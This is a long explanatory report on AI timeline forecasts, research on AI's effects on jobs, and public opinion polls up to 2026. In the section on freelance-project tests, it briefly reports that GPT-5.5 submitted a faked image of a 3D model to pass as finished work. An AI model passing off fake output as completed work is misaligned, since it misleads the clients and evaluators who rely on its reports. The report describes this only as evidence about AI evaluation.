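### The AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project, a small research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, expects all this much sooner. In April 2025 it published "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and far surpasses people by the year's end. Some of its authors already thought a later date was more likely.

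At first, progress was slower than in the scenario. In August 2025 GPT-5 had an 80% time horizon of 25 minutes, and a reader commenting on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) pointed out that one of the group's curves reached four hours by the end of the year. In April 2026 the best model's horizon was still only an hour and a half. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, judged that progress had been somewhat faster than the historical rate, but without any very large jumps. By the end of 2025 the group had built a new forecasting model, which put the full automation of programming in the early 2030s.

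The group's forecasts moved earlier again in 2026. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of anyone in the group, gave a 50% chance that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would arrive before 2029. The group defines this milestone as roughly the point where a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now thought the milestone would probably come in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development down. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

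METR's study of Anthropic was their main reason. They calculated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. This agrees with METR's two figures, since 80% of a doubling, counted in multiples, is 2^0.8 = 1.74. They then estimated the date for a Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Run the group's own model, keeping only the cases with a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
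| Extend the recent trend in AI's skill at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much each point on Epoch's index speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend researchers' own estimates of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |

The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of them rely on data from one company over a short period. The first method's result is also surprising, since in August a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November had less than a 4% chance under even the most aggressive version of the group's model. The model may have been wrong, or METR's estimate may be too high. METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up of only 1.3, and 80% of that is about 1.2. Lifland and colleagues wrote that they had published quickly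 and might have made errors, but they doubted that these would change the main conclusion.

Mowshowitz (2026), who also expects rapid progress, was less sure. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worried that some people were overreacting. He thought anyone who had listened to the companies should have changed their mind months earlier.

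### Why the forecasts are decades apart

LEAP's experts chose 2050 and the AI Futures Project chose 2027. Part of this gap comes from their definitions, since a Superhuman AI Researcher has to do one kind of work, while LEAP's AGI has to do nearly all non-physical work. But most of the disagreement must have another cause, because their forecasts also differ widely for similar targets. The AI Futures Project gave a chance of around 50% that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028, while the median LEAP expert gave AGI only a 20% chance by 2039, after allowing for the possibility that it never arrives.

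The forecasts differ partly because of timing. LEAP's panelists answered six months before METR published its study of Anthropic, and the AI Futures Project had expected later dates until that study. The forecasts also differ because the AI Futures Project assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down, whereas LEAP's panelists had to allow for regulation, war and anything else that might delay it.

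Forecasts also depend on who is asked. LEAP draws on many professions, while people who join a group that studies very fast AI progress probably thought it likely beforehand, like those at the AGI conferences of 2009 and 2012. In March 2025 AAAI published a poll in which 76% of 475 respondents, about two-thirds of them academics, thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. The question was about the method rather than the date, so someone could answer "unlikely" and still expect new ideas to produce AGI soon. The poll also came before most of the results of 2025 and 2026, but it shows that many people outside the companies doubted that scaling would be enough.

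Insiders also disagree with each other. Sarma and colleagues point out that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions. Past accuracy does not settle the dispute either, because LEAP's experts underestimated the models in the short run and the early "AI 2027" curve was an overestimate.

Much of what remains depends on whether AI will keep speeding up its own development. Suppose that each improvement in AI makes research 1.5 times as fast, but that the next improvement always takes more research than the last. The table shows how many months each improvement would take in two cases:

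| Research needed for each new improvement | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times as much as for the last | 12 | 10.4 | 9.0 | 7.8 |
| Twice as much as for the last | 12 | 16 | 21 | 28 |

In the first case, progress keeps speeding up, as I. J. Good expected in the 1960s. In the second, AI does more and more of the research, but progress still slows down. Forecasters who believe the first will expect human-level AI soon after AI can do research by itself, while those who believe the second may expect to wait decades.

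Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes the Anthropic study as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, because AI is already better at research, and improving faster, than he had believed. He takes it as only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating, because researchers also need computers for their experiments, and AI cannot build more of those as quickly as it can write code. A twofold speed-up without any obvious shortage rules out the view that computing power was already the main limit, but it could still become the limit later.

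Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept much of this evidence but still expect slower change. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published on the same day as the AI Futures Project's new forecast, they call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. They take the automation of AI research seriously but do not assume that it ends in superintelligence. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's abilities on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. They mainly argue that how soon AI affects the rest of society will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on what AI can do.

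## 2023 to 2026: evidence and forecasts on AI and jobs

Language models changed which jobs looked safe, because GPT-4 could draft a contract or write a program but could not clean a room. Economists had expected computers to take over work that follows explicit rules, and to help people with tasks such as legal writing rather than replace them. Frey and Osborne had judged low-paid workers to be most at risk.

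### Measuring exposure

Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, published the best-known estimate of which jobs language models could affect. Three of the four researchers were affiliated with OpenAI. They called a task exposed if a language model could at least halve the time a person needs for it, without lowering the quality. They proceeded as follows:

1. They took 19,265 descriptions of tasks from O\*NET, the database that Frey and Osborne had used.
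2. People familiar with language models labelled the tasks, or the broader activities they belong to. GPT-4 labelled the tasks separately. A task was "directly exposed" if a chatbot alone could halve the time, and "exposed with software" if this would require extra programs built around the model.
3. For each occupation, they added up the exposed tasks, counting those that needed extra software as half.

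Suppose an occupation has ten equally important tasks. A chatbot alone can halve the time for two of them, and it would need extra software to do the same for another four. Those four tasks count half, so the occupation's exposure is (2 + 4 × ½) ÷ 10 = 40%.

By this measure, about 80% of American workers were in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% were in occupations with at least half exposed. The second figure depends heavily on how much credit the extra software gets:

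| Tasks that need extra software | Workers with about half or more of their tasks exposed |
|---|---|
| Do not count | 3% |
| Count as half | 19% |
| Count in full | 49% |

Exposure generally rose with wages. About a third of workers in jobs that need several years of preparation had more than half of their tasks exposed, while no workers in jobs that need the least preparation did. Exposure was higher in occupations that rely on writing and programming and lower in those that rely on science and critical thinking.

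Job losses cannot be predicted from exposure alone. If a model halves the time needed for half of an accountant's work, the whole job takes a quarter less time. The employer could then cut a quarter of its accountants or have them all do more work. Eloundou and colleagues also gave no dates. Their raters knew language models well but often knew little about the occupations, and their labels matched GPT-4's for only about two-thirds of the tasks. The researchers did not weight tasks by how much they matter to the job, so barbers were scored as fairly exposed.

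### Young workers in American payroll records

Payroll records can show whether jobs have been lost in the occupations where exposure to AI suggests they might be. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used records from ADP, the largest American payroll software company, to follow millions of workers at tens of thousands of firms up to September 2025. It sorted occupations into five groups by exposure.

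In the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 6% from late 2022, while the number of older workers grew by 6% to 9%. In less exposed occupations, such as nursing aide, young workers did about as well as older ones.

Firms that employ many young programmers might have been shrinking for reasons other than AI, such as the rise in interest rates in 2022. The researchers therefore compared workers within the same firm. A company that cuts all its young staff by 10% shows no effect in this comparison, but one that cuts young programmers by 20% and young maintenance workers by 5% does. Measured this way, employment of the young workers most exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to the least exposed.

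Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used data on what people ask Claude to do. Employment of young workers fell in occupations where people mostly had Claude do the task for them, and grew in those where they mostly used it to support their own work. Salaries hardly changed.

In August 2026 the three economists published a revised version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* with data up to June. Employment of young workers in highly exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of young workers in less exposed ones. By the same measure, the gap had been 15% a year earlier. Most of the gap came from firms hiring fewer young people, and there was still no sign of widespread job losses.

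The gap remained when the economists left out technology firms and computer occupations, and when they allowed for interest rates and remote work. But in their summary, *No Widespread Displacement*, they acknowledge several weaknesses:

- The gap shrinks when they allow for workers' education.
- Some of the trends began before generative AI was in wide use.
- The gap is larger in the ADP records than in national surveys.
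- Estimates that allow for changes in each firm's overall hiring now depend more on the details of the method.

The last weakness is the most serious, because comparing workers within firms had been the best answer to the argument about interest rates. The economists describe their results as patterns in the data and do not claim to have shown that AI caused them.

They do offer a reason why AI might affect young workers most. A recent graduate's knowledge comes largely from textbooks and written procedures, which language models are also trained on. Experienced workers also know things that nobody has written down, as Polanyi argued about drivers. Employment of experienced workers has grown in occupations that depend on this kind of knowledge.

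### The Danish records

ADP's records include workers' occupations but not whether they or their employers use AI, which Danish data do cover. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed Danish workers in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, including accountants, journalists, software developers and teachers. About 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces answered in late 2024. Statistics Denmark linked their answers to official monthly records of earnings and hours.

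Workers who used chatbots with their employer's encouragement earned about 9% more than similar workers who did neither. To find out whether chatbots were the reason, the researchers compared how each group's earnings had changed since ChatGPT's release. These invented monthly earnings, in kroner, show how this works:

| | November 2022 | December 2024 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 43,600 | 45,780 | 5% |
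| Non-users | 40,000 | 42,000 | 5% |

The users earn 9% more at both dates. Their earnings grew no faster than the others', so chatbots cannot explain the difference.

Humlum and Vestergaard found that chatbots had no effect on earnings or hours, and ruled out average effects larger than 2%. The same was true for people who used chatbots every day and for those who said they saved more than an hour a day. The first version of the study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), ruled out average effects above 1%, according to a news report quoted by FlowingData (2025).

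The new title reflects a greater emphasis on changes in the work itself. About 85% of users spent some of the time they saved on other tasks. At workplaces that promoted chatbots, about 17% of users had taken on new kinds of task, such as checking what the chatbot wrote. Teachers reported having to detect homework students wrote with AI. Users were also somewhat more likely to have moved to a new occupation. The earnings of those who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers', but too few moved to affect the average.

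### Whether both studies can be right

The two main findings are compatible because they concern different people. Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed people who already had jobs in the 11 occupations in 2024. Their sample excluded graduates who never found such jobs, so steady earnings among those surveyed do not show that firms were still hiring.

Humlum and Vestergaard found the same decline among young workers in Denmark. Early-career workers held about 8% of the jobs in their study, and this share fell by about 0.6 percentage points between October 2022 and December 2024. But the share fell no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use. Humlum and Vestergaard calculated that encouragement could have lowered the share at such a workplace by at most a third of a percentage point. Since 43% of workplaces encouraged chatbot use, encouragement could account for at most 0.43 × 0.33 = 0.14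 points, less than a quarter of the decline.

The disagreement is therefore about the cause. The Danish data are good evidence against the claim that, by 2024, firms were adopting chatbots and then no longer hiring beginners. They do not rule out that some firms stopped hiring because they expected AI to do the work later. They also end in December 2024, when AI agents could do much less by themselves than in 2026.

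*AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), by researchers at Denmark's central bank, covers a longer period. It identifies firms that first reported using AI in 2023, extends each firm's growth trend from 2021 and 2022, and measures how far the firm departed from it. Compared with firms that did not use AI, the adopters were about 6% below their trend after two years and 11% below it by late 2025.

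Such a gap can open without layoffs. A firm with 50 employees at the end of 2022 that had been growing by 4% a year would expect to have about 56 three years later. If it were 11% below that, it would still have 50. The adopters mainly hired less instead of dismissing people, and the decline was sharpest among young, university-educated workers. Jobs in exposed occupations were 25% below trend, compared with 7% for other jobs. The whole effect came from firms with fewer than 100 full-time workers.

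This conflicts with the earlier Danish study, and the difference in dates does not fully explain why. A 6% gap after two years should have been visible by about the end of 2024, when Humlum and Vestergaard ruled out effects above 2% on total hours at workplaces that encouraged chatbots. The results may differ because the two teams chose different firms. Bonin and colleagues selected early adopters, while Humlum and Vestergaard relied on what workers said about their employer's policy in late 2024, and some of those policies may have been new. Bonin and colleagues warn that they have not shown cause and effect, since a firm may adopt AI and decide to hire less as part of the same plan.

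Neither Danish team found an effect on total employment. Bonin and colleagues attribute only about a quarter of the weaker employment in exposed industries to firms that adopted AI. Signe Krogstrup, a governor of the bank, said the expected transformation "has begun in Denmark", according to Xinhua's *Danish firms hire fewer workers after adopting AI* (2026). She thought the people these firms would otherwise have hired had found work elsewhere.

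Together, the studies make it likely that employers in fields exposed to AI are hiring fewer young people and that by late 2025 AI was responsible for some of this decline, though how much is still uncertain.

### AI on paid work

Employers would have more reason to stop hiring if AI could complete whole jobs. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, tested this with real freelance projects. *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet Xinzhiyuan (新智元), reports that the test has 240 projects in 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and data analysis. The median project took professionals 11.5 hours. Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI agent's work, after comparing it with a professional's.

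In October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects to this standard. In July 2026, Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1%. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

Some of the improvement up to July came from the software around the models. A second agent acted as a demanding client. It opened the files, compared them with the instructions and sent the work back until it accepted the result or the budget ran out. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on a project, three times as much as the other models, because it cost more to run. That is still a quarter of the projects' average price of about $600.

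People had to judge the results because AI judges were unreliable and rated GPT-5.5's success almost three times too high. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted a fake picture of a 3D model, and a judge could detect the fake only by opening the model.

AI did much better on single written tasks. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues at MIT FutureTech, 2026), experienced workers rated AI's answers to realistic examples of more than 6,000 tasks from their own fields. They gave more than 60,000 ratings across 41 models. On a scale from 1 to 9, a 7 meant the work was just good enough for a manager to accept without changes. Across all models, 60% of answers scored at least 7, about half were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% were better. On tasks that take a person an hour and a half, the leading models' success rate rose from about 60% in spring 2024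 to over 70% in summer 2025.

Mertens and colleagues fitted a curve to the results for all models:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(1.02 − 0.27 × log₁₀ t))

The chance that AI succeeds is 69% for a task that takes a person six minutes, 63% for one that takes an hour and 57% for one that takes ten hours. Success falls much more steeply with length in METR's tests of software tasks. If the curve for office work is this flat, AI will gradually get better at nearly everything instead of suddenly mastering one length of task after another. Workers would have more warning, but fewer of them would have work that AI cannot do.

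If the recent trend continues, leading models will complete 88% to 97% of such tasks to the minimum standard by 2030. Mertens and colleagues consider this a particularly fast scenario, because growth in computing power may slow.

In autumn 2025, AI succeeded at about 70% of tasks in one study and 2.5% of projects in the other. The MIT study covered only text tasks and used GPT-4 to select those where a language model might save time. Freelance projects may require several kinds of file, specialist software and many steps that must fit together. Most office jobs probably fall between the two. Hong, Burnham and Bye's *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026) reports that the two best models averaged 65% in October 2026 on Epoch AI's own staff tasks, such as graphic design and planning research.

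Even a high success rate does not remove the need for a person if nobody knows in advance which answers are wrong. Suppose someone takes 60 minutes to write a report and 15 minutes to check one. If AI writes the first version, the person checks every report and rewrites the bad ones:

| AI's success rate | Checking | Rewriting | Total per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | – | 60 minutes |
| 70% | 15 minutes | 18 minutes | 33 minutes |
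| 95% | 15 minutes | 3 minutes | 18 minutes |

At 70%, one person can already produce almost twice as many reports, so an employer with a fixed number of reports to write could leave many posts unfilled. The employer still needs someone who can recognise a bad report, usually an experienced worker. This fits the evidence that employers have cut back mainly on beginners, but it is unclear where they will find experienced workers later.

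### Hiring and layoffs in 2026

AI can affect jobs only where employers use it. In Denmark, the share of surveyed firms using AI rose from 15% in 2023 to 43% in 2025, according to Bonin and colleagues, and about half of the firms using it said it had not yet been profitable. In the United States, about a quarter of businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). Gallup found in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) that 53% of American employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% use it daily.

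In a YouGov poll of 1,250 American workers in the summer of 2026, about 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023 (SmarterArticles, 2026, *AI and the Jobs Never Posted*). About 9% thought AI had helped them to a promotion or other advancement, and 6% had found a kind of job that did not exist before AI. The 3% amounts to fewer than 40 people, and workers do not always know why they lost a job. Such a poll also cannot count the jobs that employers never advertised.

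AI's effect on jobs may be largest in hiring. In *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, Kaymak (2026) found that unemployment has risen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, especially among young workers. People in these occupations are taking longer to find new jobs, but they are not losing or leaving their jobs any faster.

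Slower hiring can raise unemployment even if layoffs stay the same. When the numbers of people losing and finding jobs are in balance:

unemployment rate = s ÷ (s + f)

Here s is the share of workers who lose their jobs each month, and f is the share of unemployed people who find one. If s is 1% and f is 25%, unemployment is 3.8%. If f falls to 20%, unemployment rises to 4.8%, even though workers are no more likely to lose their jobs.

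New graduates should feel slower hiring first. Larry Fink, head of the investment company BlackRock, had worried that graduates in 2026 might face their highest unemployment in years. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) checked this with government survey data for June, July and August. Unemployment among recent graduates did not jump from earlier summers, nor did it rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. The result was the same when the paper included people who wanted a job but did not count as unemployed.

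This is consistent with Kaymak's finding. Graduates enter many occupations, some of them barely exposed to AI, and a graduate who fails to become a programmer and works in a shop still counts as employed. Unemployment figures can therefore miss a decline in the quality of first jobs.

The wider American labour market was weak but not in crisis. Employers added only 29,000 jobs in September 2026, and unemployment was 4.2%, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Job Growth Cools as Research Flags Slower Hiring for Young Workers* (2026). In late November, Irwin and Brown suggested in *1m+ missing jobs* (2026) that AI may be slowing hiring instead of raising unemployment. That is consistent with the studies of young workers, but an ageing population and lower immigration can also slow job growth without raising unemployment.

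Freelance work might react sooner, since clients can stop buying it at any time. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, found that demand was shifting between kinds of work and that projects involving AI had larger budgets and more hours. Both companies have an interest in reporting good news.

### Amodei's warning

In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. Forecasts this large had usually come from campaigners, trade unions and academics rather than from people selling the technology. Amodei knew what his company was about to release, but he also had a commercial reason to make it sound powerful.

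The five years in his forecast end in May 2030. In autumn 2026 unemployment was still far below 10%, and reaching that level would put roughly ten million more Americans out of work than in September. The 19% gap for young workers in exposed occupations is in the direction he predicted but well short of half, and AI may explain only part of it. Whether his forecast comes true now depends on what happens as agents take on whole projects, which they could hardly do when he made it.

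### What economists expect

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public about the American economy in 2030 and 2050. To separate beliefs about AI from beliefs about its effects, they asked for forecasts under slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI by 2030, similar to those the LEAP panel had considered:

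| Scenario | Software | Physical work |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | AI does half of the freelance jobs that take an experienced person a day | Robots unload dishwashers in some homes |
| Moderate | AI does almost all the freelance jobs that take five days | Robots wash dishes as fast as people |
| Rapid | AI surpasses all freelance programmers | Robots can help in any home or factory |

In the rapid scenario, AI also surpasses customer service agents, paralegals and clerical workers. An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as people are today. On average, the economists gave the moderate and rapid scenarios a combined 61% chance.

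Participants forecast labour-force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, which was about 62% when they answered. Without assuming any particular scenario, they expected only a small decline, consistent with an ageing population. If AI progressed rapidly, the economists expected participation to fall to 55% by 2050. The experts attributed about half of this fall, or around 10 million lost jobs, to AI. In this case, the economists also expected the economy to grow by 3.5% a year and the richest tenth of households to own 80% of all wealth.

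Economists who accept the prospect of machines that are better than people at most tasks still expect more than half of adults to be in work or looking for it. They kept their main forecasts close to past trends because firms adopt new technology slowly, and regulation or a lack of infrastructure can delay them further. They added that governments may act to protect employment. They also pointed to earlier technologies with many uses, such as electricity, which took decades to change the economy, and people found other work.

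They can also argue, as Autor did in 2015, that automating some tasks makes the remaining ones more valuable. Even if AI becomes better than people at those too, comparative advantage may leave people some work as long as computing power is scarce.

These arguments weaken as the work left to people shrinks, and they fail if AI can do all of it cheaply. The rapid scenario comes close to that, with AI surpassing people at most but not all tasks. The economists' historical examples are a poor guide to this case because they involve machines that could do only part of what people do. Some economic models give far more extreme results. Karger and colleagues cite one by Anton Korinek in which productivity grows by more than 18% a year after AGI arrives, while wages collapse unless governments redistribute income. At the other extreme, Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points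 a year to productivity growth over ten years, because many of the tasks it can do are worth little or it cannot yet do them reliably.

The economists were much less certain about the rapid scenario than about their main forecast. Karger and colleagues found that experts' long-run economic forecasts differed mainly because they disagreed about the effects of very capable AI, and much less because they disagreed about when it would arrive. In the 1980s, Nilsson and his critics mostly argued about whether such machines would ever exist.

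About 72% of the economists supported retraining workers affected by AI, which depends on there being other work for them to do, while 37% supported a universal basic income and 14% a job guarantee. Retraining is a sensible response if labor force participation falls to 55%, but it would do little in the world Nilsson described, where machines can do the new jobs too.

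## What the public expected, from the 1980s to 2026

Economists and AI researchers have published forecasts since the 1950s, but the best evidence of what everyone else expected comes from opinion polls. Their questions cover several different things, and how worried people are is poor evidence of what they think will happen. A person can expect machines to do most human work and look forward to it, or fear for the country's jobs but feel sure of their own.

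### Few polls from the 1980s

Pollsters rarely repeated the questions they asked in the 1980s about machines and jobs, so it is hard to compare opinion then with opinion now. One American poll suggests a fairly calm mood. In January 1983 *Time* magazine, which had just named the computer its "Machine of the Year", published a survey by Yankelovich, Skelly and White. 67% of respondents thought the computer revolution would eventually raise production and living standards, although people also saw a danger of unemployment. They were this optimistic even though American unemployment was then close to 11%, the highest since the 1930s.

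The result agrees with Zeman's 1979 finding that the microchip caused near panic in Western Europe and little debate in the United States. But Zeman described what writers, unions and governments said, and they may not have spoken for the public. Similarly, the BBC's film and the questions in Parliament show that British politicians took job losses seriously, but not how many people expected them. The evidence of public belief in human-level AI is little more than anecdotes, such as the one about the reader's friends who thought Nilsson's colleagues had watched too much television.

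### Machine workers in fiction

Fiction had already given people a picture of machine workers. The word "robot" comes from *R.U.R.*, a play by the Czech writer Karel Čapek that opened in 1921. In the play, a factory sells artificial workers so cheaply that people stop working and eventually stop having children. The robots then rebel and kill everyone except one builder. In the film *The Terminator* (1984), machines threaten people's lives rather than their jobs. A military computer starts a nuclear war and sends machines to hunt the survivors.

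Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Player Piano* (1952) is much closer to what economists argued about. Vonnegut had worked for General Electric, where he saw a machine tool that ran without a machinist. In the novel, engineers record a skilled machinist's movements on tape and play them back to control the machines, so, like the team that built Stanley, they don't need anyone to put the skill into words. Machines take over nearly all production, and most of the people they replace have to join the army or a public works corps. They have houses and appliances, but they miss being needed. Nilsson later listed this loss of purpose among people's fears about automation.

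Such stories may have made real forecasts easier to dismiss, because a prediction about office work could sound like the plot of a film. The clearest example is Steven Mnuchin, who said he had been thinking of a robot from *Star Wars* when he dismissed the loss of jobs to AI in 2017. Daniel Bell also dismissed the idea of factories with hardly any workers as "science fiction" in 1965, but he based his judgment on a study of 36 industries.

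Fiction can also make people take a forecast more seriously. The BBC introduced its 1978 film as science fiction that had come true, to persuade viewers that the microchip mattered. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) quotes Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota who fears that self-driving trucks will take his job. He brought up *The Terminator* and said "people relate to that".

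These examples show how people talked about forecasts, but not why they believed or doubted them. Someone who thought machine workers were impossible could have called the idea a fairy tale instead of science fiction. Comparing the expectations of people who had and hadn't seen such films would provide better evidence. Even if fiction made the idea easier to dismiss, most Americans still thought, three decades after *The Terminator*, that machines would take over much human work.

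### Other people's jobs

In the summer of 2015, the Pew Research Center asked 2,001 American adults whether they expected machines to take over "much of the work currently done by humans" within 50 years. Of those surveyed, 15% thought this would definitely happen, another 50% thought it probably would, and only 7% ruled it out (Smith, 2016, *Public Predictions for the Future of Workforce Automation*). College graduates were more doubtful than people who had never been to college.

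Pew also asked workers whether their own job would still exist in its current form in 50 years, and 80% thought it would. Judging by the groups that Smith reports, about 60% of workers expected machines to do much human work. At least 40% must therefore have expected this and still thought their own job would survive in its current form. Only 11% were concerned about losing their current job to a machine, while 26% were concerned about losing it because their company was badly run.

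Both beliefs can be true. If machines eliminate a tenth of all jobs, everyone who predicted fewer jobs is right, and nine in ten workers still keep theirs. But "much of the work" suggests far more than a tenth, and few jobs stay in their current form for 50 years, so many of these workers were probably too confident. Their confidence also did not match the economists' estimates. Frey and Osborne had put managers at low risk, but only 23% of managers and executives were sure their job would survive unchanged, compared with 41% of manual workers.

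Pew surveyed 4,135 adults in May 2017, again asking about automation. *Automation in Everyday Life* (Smith and Anderson, 2017) reports that 77% thought it realistic that machines might one day do many human jobs. When asked about that prospect, 72% said they were worried and 33% said they were enthusiastic; some were both. About three-quarters expected that the economy would not create many new, better-paying jobs, contrary to economists' usual reassurance. Yet only 30% of workers thought machines were likely to do most of their own job within their lifetime, and 7% thought it very likely.

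Europeans were also uneasy. In the European Union's Eurobarometer survey of March 2017, 72% agreed that robots and AI steal people's jobs.

Aaron Smith, who led Pew's research, explained in Axios' *Americans just don't fear robots* (2017) that "for many people, this isn't real until it actually happens to them." Pew's data are consistent with this. About 6% of adults said they had lost a job, pay or hours because their employer brought in a machine or a program. Among workers who had, 57% expected machines to do most of their job within their lifetime, compared with 28% of other workers. But their jobs may also have been easier to automate, which would justify their greater worry.

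The public was justifiably cautious about dates. About two-thirds of people Pew surveyed expected most vehicles on the road to be driverless within 50 years, but only 9% expected this within ten years, by 2027. The machine-learning researchers surveyed a year earlier had given lorry driving a 50% chance of automation within ten years, but they were forecasting only when it would be feasible, whereas Pew asked about the vehicles people would be using.

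Most people also supported some of the remedies that Nilsson had discussed in the 1980s. If machines could do many human jobs, 60% would favour a guaranteed income for everyone, and 58% would favour a national programme that paid people to do jobs even if machines could do them faster or more cheaply. Nilsson had considered such a programme an unpleasant way of handing out money. The most popular idea, with 85% support, was to limit machines mainly to work that is dangerous or unhealthy for people.

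### After ChatGPT

Gallup regularly asks American workers whether they worry that their own jobs will "become obsolete because of technology" in the near future (Gallup 2023). From 2017, when the figures begin, to 2021, the share who worried about this stayed between 13% and 17%. It then rose from 15% in 2021 to 22% in August 2023. Gallup's *More U.S. Workers Fear Technology Making Their Jobs Obsolete* (2023) attributes almost the whole increase to workers with college degrees, among whom the share rose from 8% to 20%. Among workers without degrees it stayed at about 24%. Graduates had good reason to become more worried, because ChatGPT could write and program.

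Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reports that 27% of workers were worried, up from 20% in 2025, which was slightly below the 2023 figure. Gallup interviewed only 491 workers in 2023, so small changes mean little, but the rise from 15% to 27% in five years is too large to be chance.

General feelings about AI followed a different course. Pew Research Center (2026) has asked since 2021 whether people are more excited or more concerned about the increased use of AI in daily life:

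| Survey | More concerned | Equally concerned and excited | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Pew carried out the second survey about two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The share of people more concerned than excited jumped over the next eight months and has hardly changed since, although AI has improved enormously. Pew asks only which feeling is stronger, so people who were already more concerned could have become much more worried without changing their answer.

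Americans increasingly expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. In August 2024, Pew Research Center found that 64% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, and by June 2026 the figure was 71%. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reported that 79% expected fewer jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025. Among adults under 30, the share rose from 62% to 75%, shortly after economists began to find that employers were hiring fewer young people in occupations exposed to AI.

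The share of people who expect AI to create more jobs depends heavily on the question. Only 5% of Pew's respondents expected more jobs. In a May 2026 poll by CBS News (2026), 18% thought AI would increase the number of jobs and 65% thought AI would decrease it. CBS News specified no time frame and didn't offer a "not sure" option, whereas Pew did and 14% of its respondents chose it. Without that option, some unsure respondents may have guessed that jobs would increase.

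In August 2025, 71% of Americans were also concerned about AI "putting too many people out of work permanently", according to New India Abroad's *Americans fear AI permanently displacing workers, Reuters/Ipsos poll finds*. This concern is close to the idea of technological unemployment, which most economists had argued against since the 1960s.

Americans expect these losses even though they are not very impressed by AI. When Gallup asked them to compare AI with people at tasks such as driving and giving medical or financial advice, they tended to rate it as worse at every task, though more of them than in 2023 thought it was about as good as a person. They may expect AI to improve, or they may think employers will accept worse work if it costs less.

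Far fewer people expect to lose their own job. SAN's *Half of Americans are using AI at work* reports a Gallup poll in which 18% of American employees thought AI or automation was likely to eliminate their job within five years. The share was 23% among those in organisations that had adopted AI. The two answers are easier to reconcile than those of 2015, because if 18% of jobs did disappear, the 79% who expect fewer jobs would also be right.

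### The public and the experts

Pew's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) put the same questions to the public and to about 1,000 American AI experts, whom Pew found through conferences on the subject. The Forecasting Research Institute included members of the public in its LEAP survey of April and May 2026, so both surveys allow a comparison:

| | Public | Experts |
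|---|---|---|
| **Pew, 2024 survey** | | |
| More concerned than excited about AI | 51% | 15% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 64% | 39% |
| AI will have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years | 17% | 56% |
| **LEAP, 2026** | | |
| AI will have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years | 42% | 57.5% |
| AI will make people better at solving problems | 49% | 73% |
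| AI will make people worse at forming meaningful relationships | 67% | 68% |
| Median date for AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time | 2037 | 2030 |

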